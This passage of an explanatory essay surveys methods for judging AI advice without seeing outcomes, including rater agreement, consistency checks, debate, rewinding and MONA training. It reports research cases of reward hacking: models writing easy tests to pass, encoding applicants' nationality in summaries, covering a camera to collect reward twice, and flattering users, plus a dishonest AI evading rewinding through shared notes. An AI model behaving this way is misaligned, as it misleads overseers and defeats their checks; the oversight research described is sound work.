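One safeguard is to record the advice before anyone acts on it. For an AI system, that means saving the exact request, the model version, the full answer, and a numerical forecast. Spetzler and colleagues contrast "There's a good chance that this new technology will work" with an estimate of a 70% chance that it will succeed and be available by next March. Nobody can later claim the numerical forecast meant something else. The record should also state what evidence would have changed the recommendation, since an adviser can easily invent reasons afterwards.

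The other precaution is to hide the result from the reviewers. The anaesthetists who judged identical care more harshly when the injury was permanent could not have done so without being told about the injury. Baron and Hershey point out that the criticism "they should have gathered more information" is equally true whether things went well or badly, but a bad result makes it more noticeable. Reviewers who must write down their criticisms before learning the result also can't apply this one only to failures.

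Reviewers can sometimes guess a result that has been removed from a case file. If a hospital sends them only cases that ended in a complaint, they will guess how each one ended, so it should mix in cases that went well. It may also be worth showing reviewers the result at the end, because when they can't see all of the adviser's reasoning, a failure is some evidence about the part they missed. If they record a rating before and after seeing the result, the difference shows how much the result changed their rating.

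### How far expert reviewers agree

If two experts read the same reasoning and reach different verdicts, at least one verdict depends on who did the reading. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. That sounds respectable, but each committee accepted only about 22.5% of papers, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about 35%. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

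kappa = 1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 26/35 ≈ 0.26

More than half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejections under the other.

Doctors often disagree about whether better care could have prevented a patient's death. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had 14 trained internists judge this for 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 would mean complete consistency.

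Using several raters helps, provided that they work separately. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

When r is 0.3, the reliability of the average rating is 0.56 with three raters, 0.68 with five and 0.81 with ten. Ten experts per case is affordable for a sample of an AI system's advice, but not for all of it. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated. If every rater is impressed by confident prose, adding raters makes the average more precise but doesn't remove that shared bias. Raters who discuss a case before scoring it may together provide little more information than one rater.

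An overseer might use AI systems as raters instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges about which of two answers was better in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the humans agreed with each other in 81%. It also found that AI judges could favour an answer because it was longer or came first. Agreement with people shows that an AI judge has similar preferences, including any mistaken ones. Ten copies of one model also can't stand in for ten independent raters, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

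### The business judgment rule

American courts have reviewed company directors' decisions by their process for more than a century. Under the *business judgment rule*, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. If a shareholder sues over a decision that lost money, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption. This is partly because judges are not business experts and partly because directors would stop taking good risks if they had to pay for every one that failed.

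*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the best-known case in which directors lost, concerned a sale that seemed to turn out well. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell it for $55 a share when the shares had been trading at about $38. They decided in a meeting of about two hours, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They hadn't read the agreement or seen a study of what the company was worth. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent. The high premium didn't excuse them, because they had no way of knowing whether the company was worth more.

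The following year Delaware let companies protect directors from having to pay damages for this kind of carelessness. Boards also began buying outside opinions that a price was fair, and critics complained that the opinions served mainly to give boards a paper record. Any process standard that people know about in advance has this weakness. It could be worse with AI advisers, which can easily produce a long, orderly justification for almost any recommendation. The written reasons may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer.

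The rule makes sense for directors because courts withdraw the presumption when a director has a conflict of interest, such as owning part of the company on the other side of the deal. An overseer would need a comparable way to find out what an AI adviser is aiming for before giving it the same presumption.

### Whether good process predicts good results

Spetzler and colleagues claim that in some business decisions, poor process loses half to three-quarters of the potential value. They support this with cases from their own practice rather than a comparison between firms that use the six elements and firms that don't.

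*Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, is the best-known test of a related idea. The researchers gave 360 people from the Pittsburgh area seven kinds of task, which measured, for example, whether money already spent swayed their choices and whether their confidence matched their knowledge. The participants also reported which bad outcomes they had experienced, from throwing out spoiled food to spending a night in jail. People who did better on the tasks reported fewer bad outcomes, with a correlation of 0.29. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for cognitive ability and social background.

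A correlation of 0.29 means that, of two people picked at random, the better decision-maker would have the better record about 59% of the time. That is modest, but luck keeps such correlations low even when process matters a lot. Suppose half of all advisers recommend an option that succeeds 70% of the time, and the other half recommend one that succeeds 50% of the time. If a reviewer could tell the two groups apart perfectly, the reviewer's ratings would still correlate only 0.20 with the result of a single case, but 0.72 with each adviser's average result over 25 cases.

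The Pittsburgh study has other limits. Participants reported their own histories, and people who decide carefully may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. The study also tested people's general skills, so it doesn't directly show that a panel can read one recommendation and predict how well it will work.

The NeurIPS papers allow a more direct comparison between experts' ratings and later success. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The scores had no correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, and the accepted papers may have been too similar in quality for a correlation to show. Still, Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers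 were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting excellent ones. If reviewers of AI advice are similar, an overseer should use them to catch bad recommendations and not to rank the good ones. The Penda panel's ratings also improved far more clearly than patients' results did, which is another reason not to treat a higher rating as a better outcome.

In a 2003 chapter on assessing decision quality, Keren and Bruine de Bruin raised a more basic objection to process standards. They argued that no standard is neutral, because any verdict depends on the judge's model of good decision-making. Published checklists differ. The National Academies' *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2026), a guide for transport officials, lists four components. Sound facts and clear values match two of the six elements, but the guide also covers whether a decision is acceptable to politicians and the public, and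 whether it can adapt to new information. A sound plan to close a popular road might score well on the six elements but badly on the guide's test of practicality.

The guide's account of poker is also debatable. It describes the correct play as the one most likely to win, even if the chance of winning is only 51%. By Edwards's standard the stakes matter too, so a 40% chance of winning $100 is a better bet than a 51% chance of winning $10.

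Keren and Bruine de Bruin seem right that a process standard can't justify itself. People value careful reasoning largely because they expect it to lead to better results over many decisions, so somebody has to check that it does. The objection is weaker when the fault is obvious, because an adviser who ignored a stated allergy would fail nearly any standard.

### Blind ratings of AI and human advice

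In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. Each of 161 raters handled two requests and compared four replies to each without knowing who wrote them. The replies were the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and answers from GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. Raters scored the replies on qualities such as clarity, support and likely effectiveness, then ranked them.

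The raters clearly preferred both AI systems to the top-voted human comment. They also rated GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost everything, although GPT-5 scored higher on general benchmarks. In the rankings, the difference between the two models could have been due to chance.

Kumar and colleagues call these raters experts but acknowledge that they may not be. The raters were online workers who reported jobs such as teacher, personal trainer or human-resources officer. Concealing the source of the answers only partly worked, because raters identified AI answers as AI far more often than they mistook human answers for AI.

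The length of the replies is a bigger worry. In a second study, another 49 raters, bringing the total to 210, compared edited versions of 25 of the top Reddit comments and GPT-4o answers. The original comments averaged 113 words and the GPT-4o answers 191. When an AI model edited the human comments freely, they grew to 317 words and came first for "overall best". When it had to follow the earlier raters' suggestions and keep to roughly the original length, they averaged 120 words and came last. The longer versions may have contained better advice, but the raters may also have mistaken length for thoroughness.

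The raters also ranked the replies differently when asked which would bring the most long-term benefit, putting an edited GPT-4o answer first instead of the edited human one. They had to imagine this benefit, because nobody in either study followed the advice. The method assumes that professional advisers can tell from one reading what would help a stranger over several months.

### Economic theory as the standard

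Choukhmane and colleagues avoided the disagreements between raters by comparing AI advice with a mathematical model of how people should save and invest over a lifetime. Their method worked as follows:

1. About 1,000 Americans wrote requests for advice on spending and investing, and 952 passed the quality checks.
2. The researchers simulated 1,000 people from age 22, with random pay rises, job losses and investment returns.
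3. Each simulated year, GPT-5.2 answered a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment, with the simulated person's figures inserted.
4. A smaller AI model turned the answer into dollar amounts, which determined the person's finances for the next year.

The researchers could compare these lives with what the survey respondents actually did, and with the model's best choices under the same luck. If people followed the advice, nearly everyone would have over $10,000 in savings by age 30. Nearly everyone would also invest in diversified stock funds, with the share in stocks falling after age 45. On these broad points, GPT-5.2's advice was closer to the theory than most respondents' choices were.

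GPT-5.2 did worse on finer points. It tended to recommend round numbers and fixed rules, too little spending in retirement, and sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them. A more detailed request written by the researchers reduced some of these faults, but the model still let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. Results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Terra.

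The advice also varied with who wrote the request. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of the work, reports that requests from people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than requests from people with high literacy. Men's requests led to larger recommended holdings of stock funds than women's. About a third of that gap came from GPT-5.2 giving different advice when the researchers labelled the same request as a man's or a woman's. A reviewer who read only one of the two answers might have found nothing wrong with it.

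The comparison depends on how realistic the model is. Choukhmane and colleagues assume that everyone retires at 65, dies by 90 and values spending according to one standard formula. They also set the returns on individual shares and cryptocurrency so that neither could improve a portfolio of bonds and a stock index, which means that advice to avoid them was bound to look good. The simulated people can't borrow, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of GPT-5.2's advice about debt, even though "debt" was among the most common words in the real requests.

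The step that converted the advice into dollar amounts may also have introduced errors. For the 26-year-old who wanted to go out more, the smaller model recorded $5,400 of new savings in bonds, which is exactly twelve times $450, the midpoint of the $300–600 that GPT-5.2 had suggested setting aside each month for fun. If that is where the figure came from, the smaller model counted fun money as savings and recorded $17,845 saved that year instead of $12,445. One example can't show how common such errors are, but a human could estimate that by checking a random sample of the conversions.

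### When the recommendation changes the reviewer's threshold

Reviewers often see an AI system's recommendation before they judge the case. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested how this affects them. They showed 290 British adults sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no AI help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation.

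Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before accepting that a theme was present. To see how both can be true, suppose two reviewers each judge 100 real matches and 100 false ones:

| | Real matches accepted | False matches accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 70 | 20 | 150 of 200 |
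| Lenient reviewer | 80 | 30 | 150 of 200 |

If accepting a match means accusing somebody of a crime, the lenient reviewer accuses ten more innocent people. Benk and Miller measured the threshold with the formula

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real matches accepted, F is the share of false ones accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A higher c means a more cautious reviewer. In the table it falls from 0.16 to −0.16, a drop of 0.32. In the experiment, a recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34.

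Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, which may be too strong. The baseline in their analysis was 1.16, well on the cautious side of zero, so the recommendations moved people towards the middle. Whether that is harmful depends on which kind of error is worse, and in a word puzzle neither has real consequences. They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about this kind of task.

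The finding still gives overseers a reason to compare reviewers' two kinds of error separately, using test cases with known answers. Hiding the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded an independent judgement may also be worthwhile. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold 0.09 below that of people with no AI help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

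## Tests of AI advisers that need no outcome

Reading an adviser's reasoning works best when the reviewer could have produced similar reasoning. A reviewer who knows much less than the adviser may not be able to tell a good argument from a plausible mistake. But the reviewer can restart an AI adviser and give it the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time. This can show that some of the adviser's answers must be wrong, though it doesn't reveal any counterfactual outcome.

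### Questions whose answers must fit together

Suppose an AI system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team can't win without getting through, so at least one figure is wrong, and an overseer who knows nothing about football can see this. The example is adapted from *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023). A *consistency check* is a set of related questions and a rule that the true answers must satisfy. If the adviser's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

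The same method works on a recommendation. Suppose an AI advises a company to launch a product in spring, giving it a 60% chance of making a profit, compared with 55% in autumn. In separate conversations, the overseer asks three more questions about a spring launch:

- How likely is a rival to launch first? The AI answers 50%.
- How likely is a profit if the rival does? The AI answers 30%.
- How likely is a profit if the rival doesn't? The AI answers 70%.

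These answers imply a 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 50% chance of profit, not 60%. Because 50% is below the figure for autumn, the overseer has good reason to question the recommendation without knowing anything about the market. Each question has to specify a spring launch, because otherwise the AI might also be predicting what the company will decide.

Researchers ran a looser check of this kind when they sent GPT-5.2 the same financial question labelled as a man's and then as a woman's. It was looser because women's longer life expectancy could justify some difference in the advice.

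Fluri and colleagues first tested chess programs, which play far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither player can castle. Yet when they did this to 200,000 such positions, the program Leela Chess Zero changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of them, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In one position from a real game, Leela gave the player a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once the player had made that move. Having Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

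They also asked two of OpenAI's language models to forecast future events. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
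| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. But GPT-4 improved much less on the last rule, which involves four forecasts, than on the others. More complicated checks may therefore still find mistakes in models that pass the simple ones.

In a third test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the real suspect but granted it to an otherwise identical invented suspect with a worse criminal record. Because of selective labels, a court's records could never show that such a refusal was a mistake.

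### Why a consistent adviser can still be wrong

Suppose the AI had instead given a 40% chance of profit if the rival launches first and an 80% chance if it doesn't. If the rival has a 50% chance of launching first, these figures imply a 60% chance of profit, so the AI passes the check. But if the rival is actually 90% likely to launch first, the chance of profit is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 44%, and the company should wait until autumn. The AI's answers agree because they all follow from the same mistaken belief. An AI that answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question about the future would also satisfy the first two rules in the table, even though its forecasts would be useless.

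An overseer can also miss inconsistencies. If they run 300 randomly chosen checks and find no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Searching for failures helps. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures in Leela when a program searched for them as when they picked positions at random.

Training a model to pass particular checks may not make it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, its large violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An overseer should therefore keep some checks secret from the developer.

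### One model arguing, or two

A reviewer who can't judge an argument alone might do better with help from another AI. In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer and a less knowledgeable judge can question the model. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. Researchers hope the debaters will expose each other's mistakes, including ones the judge would have missed.

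In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, to 60.0%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant.

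The debate result is weaker than it looks. Because that group started below 50%, its accuracy would have risen even if the debate had only confused people into guessing. Judging by the percentages, the group had about 90 people, too few to be confident that 57.6% is better than guessing. Combining several people's judgements after they read the debate gave a stronger result. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

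Debate was less reliable when AI models replaced the human judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. An overseer who wants to automate judging therefore has to test the particular model that will do it.

### The comparison that matters for advice

In the study by Carro and colleagues, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would have been right only 50% of the time. A real adviser recommends the option it favours. Researchers call a test that allows this *open consultancy*, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls it a cleaner comparison because nobody forces the consultant to defend a false answer. It is also harder to beat, because if the consultant is right 75%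 of the time, a judge can score 75% by always agreeing.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, made this comparison in two experiments and found that the extra help they gave the judges had no overall advantage. In the first, 192 people each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a chatbot that had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This half scored 73% and the others 69%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did. They did better than the others on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong.

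Participants scored 71% overall, so they would have done better by always accepting the chatbot's original answer. They corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers (about 38%). But to finish at 71%, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 correct answers (about 18%).

When an adviser is right three times as often as it is wrong, a reviewer lowers accuracy unless they are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. These participants were only about twice as likely. For an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely. So as AI advisers improve, a reviewer who once raised accuracy can start to lower it, even if they review as well as before.

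In 72 conversations, people got the answer right despite the chatbot's original mistake. In 40 of these, they had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several of its replies, or both. Some were in effect checking its consistency by hand. Recchia and colleagues warn that such checking would probably fail against a model that is good at deceiving people, or one whose false beliefs fit together.

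In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each saw an AI's answers to 48 such questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Those with the list scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and the AI scored 75%. Ten other people who researched the questions with no AI help also scored 73%. Research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they counted anything that supported one of its claims as support for its conclusion. This is another reason for reviewers to form their own view before they see the recommendation.

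All these studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure whether a debate changed people's minds for the better, and not only how far it changed them. There is no known answer to whether a bridge should be closed, so an overseer who relies on debate for that decision must assume that the better option is easier to defend, as the true answer seems to be on some factual questions. This assumption is fairly plausible if the debaters disagree about whether the steel has cracked, but less so if one puts the risk of collapse at 2% and the other at 4%, because both can argue honestly and the judge cannot tell from any single fact who is right.

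Debate may be most useful when the adviser has read something that the judge hasn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that in earlier experiments where debaters could quote from a passage, the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could read the passage too. If an AI bases its advice on thousands of pages of inspection reports, a second AI could point the overseer to the page that the first one left out.

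### Checking a long argument in small pieces

Someone who can't follow a whole argument may still be able to check any single step. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such checks give someone good reason to accept a claim. In one of their examples, a conference organiser asks an AI for a schedule with no conflicts and then checks randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker is free at the scheduled time.

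Suppose the schedule breaks 10% of its requirements. Each random check has a 90% chance of missing the problem, so the chance that 29 checks all miss it is about 4.7% (0.9²⁹). The AI can't change these odds by arguing well, because the organiser picks the requirements at random and compares them with fixed records.

People also make mistakes when checking. If the organiser wrongly fails a requirement 1% of the time and rejects the schedule after any failure, 29 checks will reject a perfect schedule about 25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of checks that keeps both kinds of error acceptably low. They used only AI models as checkers in their simulations, so they haven't shown how reliably people can check.

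The method covers only claims that are definitely true or false. It applies to "this schedule has no conflicts" but not to the recommendation "hold the conference in May", though it may apply to some of the reasons for that recommendation. Random checks also often miss isolated errors. If the schedule breaks only one of 1,000 requirements, 29 checks will miss the error about 97% of the time.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) deals with isolated errors by considering only *robust* conclusions, those that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements behind them were wrong. It suggests making a conclusion more robust by asking several people the same question, or asking it in different words, and taking the majority answer.

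*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of records and decides which laws a company has broken. Suppose its verdict follows from 10,000 small judgements, and would change only if more than 10% of them were wrong. If the verdict is wrong, either the AI combined the judgements incorrectly, which a separate part of the method checks, or more than 1,000 of the judgements are wrong. In the second case, a human expert who checks 29 judgements at random will probably find a wrong one.

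A dishonest AI could try to avoid this by adjusting its later answers to fit what the expert has already asked. *Rewinding* prevents it from doing so:

1. Let the AI work out all its judgements, then save a copy of its exact state.
2. Ask it about one judgement.
3. Restore the saved copy, which has no record of that question.
4. Ask it about another.

Because the AI answers each question without knowing about the others, it can do no better than if it had written down all its judgements in advance. The overseer doesn't need to trust any AI, whereas the theory behind debate assumes that one of the debaters is truthful. In an experiment, Guan and colleagues used a program that recognises handwritten digits in place of a human judge. Their method consulted the program about 76 times, while running the largest computation directly would have meant consulting it about 67 million times.

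Rewinding fails if the AI can keep notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't restore, such as a shared file. Much everyday advice also isn't robust in the required sense. For example, ChatGPT's advice to Bethany Crystal depended largely on its judgement that the spots on her legs might mean a bleeding risk, and changing that judgement would have changed the advice.

### Training on approval instead of results

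An overseer who trains an adviser by *reinforcement learning* also has to decide what to reward. The model tries different actions, and training strengthens those that lead to high rewards. If the rewards depend on later results, the model may learn to manipulate how people measure those results. To avoid this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

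Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term with a person's or another system's judgement:

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn long plans, but training doesn't reward a step for later benefits the overseer can't foresee.

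In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program and received a score based on how many of its own tests the program passed. Here are invented rewards for two ways of writing the tests:

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing valid tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Later reward for a program that passes them | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when choosing tests | 1.5 | 1.9 |
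| What MONA counts when choosing tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training rewards easy tests more than thorough ones, while MONA rewards both equally unless the overseer approves more of thorough ones. In the real experiment, the model given ordinary training wrote easy tests and scored highly on them, but its programs did badly on independent tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but wrote better programs.

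In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications. It described an English applicant's finances in more worrying terms than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's, and its decisions were more accurate than was possible without knowing nationality. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without that information, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

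The third experiment used a simple computer game in which a program was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Programs trained to plan far ahead used one block to cover the camera and then collected the reward twice, but the MONA program didn't.

MONA's advantage disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The hidden references to nationality came back because they led the copy to better decisions. The researchers see a similar danger in letting overseers rate advice after seeing a simulated outcome.

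However, the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for MONA to learn a move like that. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where an AI recommends the 50% option because it has noticed something that raises the chance to 90%. An overseer who hasn't noticed it will approve of the 70% option, and in each such case the chance of success will be 20 percentage points lower than it could have been.

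Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought people could still detect and fix most of the problems it prevents. Their experiments were also small. The two with language models lasted only two steps each, and in the programming one they told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that it would have room to improve in training.

### Advice that people like too much

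MONA prevents a model from learning to manipulate rewards over several steps, but flattery takes only one step. If people rate replies higher for agreeing with them, training on their approval will teach the model to agree. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve this problem. Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people prefer flattering AI advice, even though it leaves them more convinced that they are right in a conflict and less willing to repair it.

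This is awkward for MONA, because only approval guides the model towards good long-term results. Suppose someone asks whether to apologise after a quarrel. An honest yes might get an average rating of 6 out of 10, and a reply blaming the other person might get an 8. Training on those ratings favours the second reply, whatever happens to the friendship. Using a rater from outside the quarrel should help, since the reply doesn't flatter them, but they may still prefer advice that sounds warm and supportive.

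A consistency check can detect some flattery without anyone rating the advice. The overseer writes a neutral account of a quarrel between two people and gives it to the AI in two separate conversations, posing as one person in the first and the other in the second. If the AI tells each person that the other is entirely to blame, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

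## Simulations and games in which every option can be scored

Anyone can set up a chess position again and try a different move, which isn't possible with a quarrel. The players see the whole board, and no dice or cards affect the game. A computer can therefore estimate what would have happened after a move that nobody played. So counterfactual outcomes are mostly not a problem in games, and some of the methods that work there also work, less well, on advice.

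### Scoring a chess move by what it gives away

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations and gives each position a value, usually in *centipawns*, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. The overseer can score a move by its *centipawn loss*, which is the engine's value for the position after the best move it can find minus its value for the position after the move the player made. In an example from *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), Black's move was 0.19 pawns worse than the engine's choice, a loss of 19 centipawns. The score is the same whether Black goes on to win or lose.

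A chess game has one result but dozens of moves that can be scored. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) therefore proposes updating players' ratings from the quality of their moves instead of waiting for results to accumulate.

Raw centipawn losses can mislead, because losing a pawn in a level position may cost the game, while a player who is far ahead can usually afford it. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) converts the engine's values into chances of winning, following the chess site Lichess. Lichess's formula is

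chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

where c is the position's value in centipawns. Falling from 0 to −100 lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 41%, but falling from 800 to 700 lowers it only from 95% to 93%. *LLM CHESS* (2025), which tests language models at chess, calls a loss of 10 percentage points an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder.

As *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out, engines score moves as if they were playing against themselves. People are worse than engines at turning an advantage into a win. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that amateurs did so less often than an engine set to amateur strength, given the same advantage. The paper therefore lowers one estimated average score from 0.71 to 0.63, where a win counts as 1.

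The best move to recommend can depend on who will play the rest of the game. Suppose a sacrifice wins 70% of the time if an engine plays the remaining moves but 30% of the time if a beginner does, while a quieter move wins 60% of the time with the engine and 55% with the beginner. The engine would score the quieter move as an inaccuracy, but it is better advice for a beginner. Similarly, a treatment that works only if the patient takes it six times a day can be poor advice for someone who is unlikely to keep to that schedule.

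### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker adds luck and hidden cards. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Professionals consider that margin huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe a way to learn more from each hand. The evaluator first writes down a rough estimate of how many chips each situation is worth to the player. Then, for each chance event, such as the deal of a card, the evaluator does the following:

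1. Average the estimates over everything that could have happened, weighted by probability.
2. Subtract the estimate for what did happen.
3. Add the difference to the chips the player won or lost.

Suppose a player receives a king or a jack with equal probability, and the evaluator estimates that a king is worth 3 chips and a jack −2. The average is 0.5. The correction is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 after a king and 0.5 + 2 = +2.5 after a jack. Here are four equally likely hands:

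| Card | Chips won | Correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| King | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Jack | −1 | +2.5 | 1.5 |
| Jack | −3 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average is still 1 chip, but the variance falls from 10 to 1.25, so the evaluator needs only an eighth as many hands for the same precision. The estimates can be wrong, as in the table, where a king actually brings in 4 chips on average, not 3. The corrections still average zero because each one is the average of the possible values minus the value drawn. Poor estimates remove less of the luck, and very poor ones can add noise, but they don't bias the result.

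The probabilities have to be right. If the dealer secretly dealt kings 60% of the time, the corrections would average −0.5 and the player would look half a chip worse than they were.

An earlier method, MIVAT, corrected for the cards in this way. AIVAT also corrects for the player's own random choices. A good poker program might bluff one time in three, and whether it bluffs in a particular hand is also luck. The evaluator can correct for this if the program's probabilities are available, but a human player's probabilities rarely are.

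AIVAT's other addition relies on the program's private cards being hidden from opponents. In an example from Burch and colleagues, which uses a small poker game called Leduc hold'em, a player holds a queen against a king, the shared card is a jack, and the player loses 5 chips. If the player had held the other jack, they would have had a pair, and the same betting would have won 5 chips. The evaluator can calculate this counterfactual outcome because the opponent, unable to see the card, would have had no reason to bet differently. AIVAT averages the outcomes over all the cards the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play that way with each.

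Burch and colleagues tested this on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation of a hand's result fell from 25.96 chips to 8.10. The number of hands required is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. An evaluator would need about 51,000 hands instead of 530,000 for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.1 chips a hand.

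The correction can also change who is judged the better player. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that the program Pluribus lost chips overall in a 10,000-hand experiment against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it had played better than they had.

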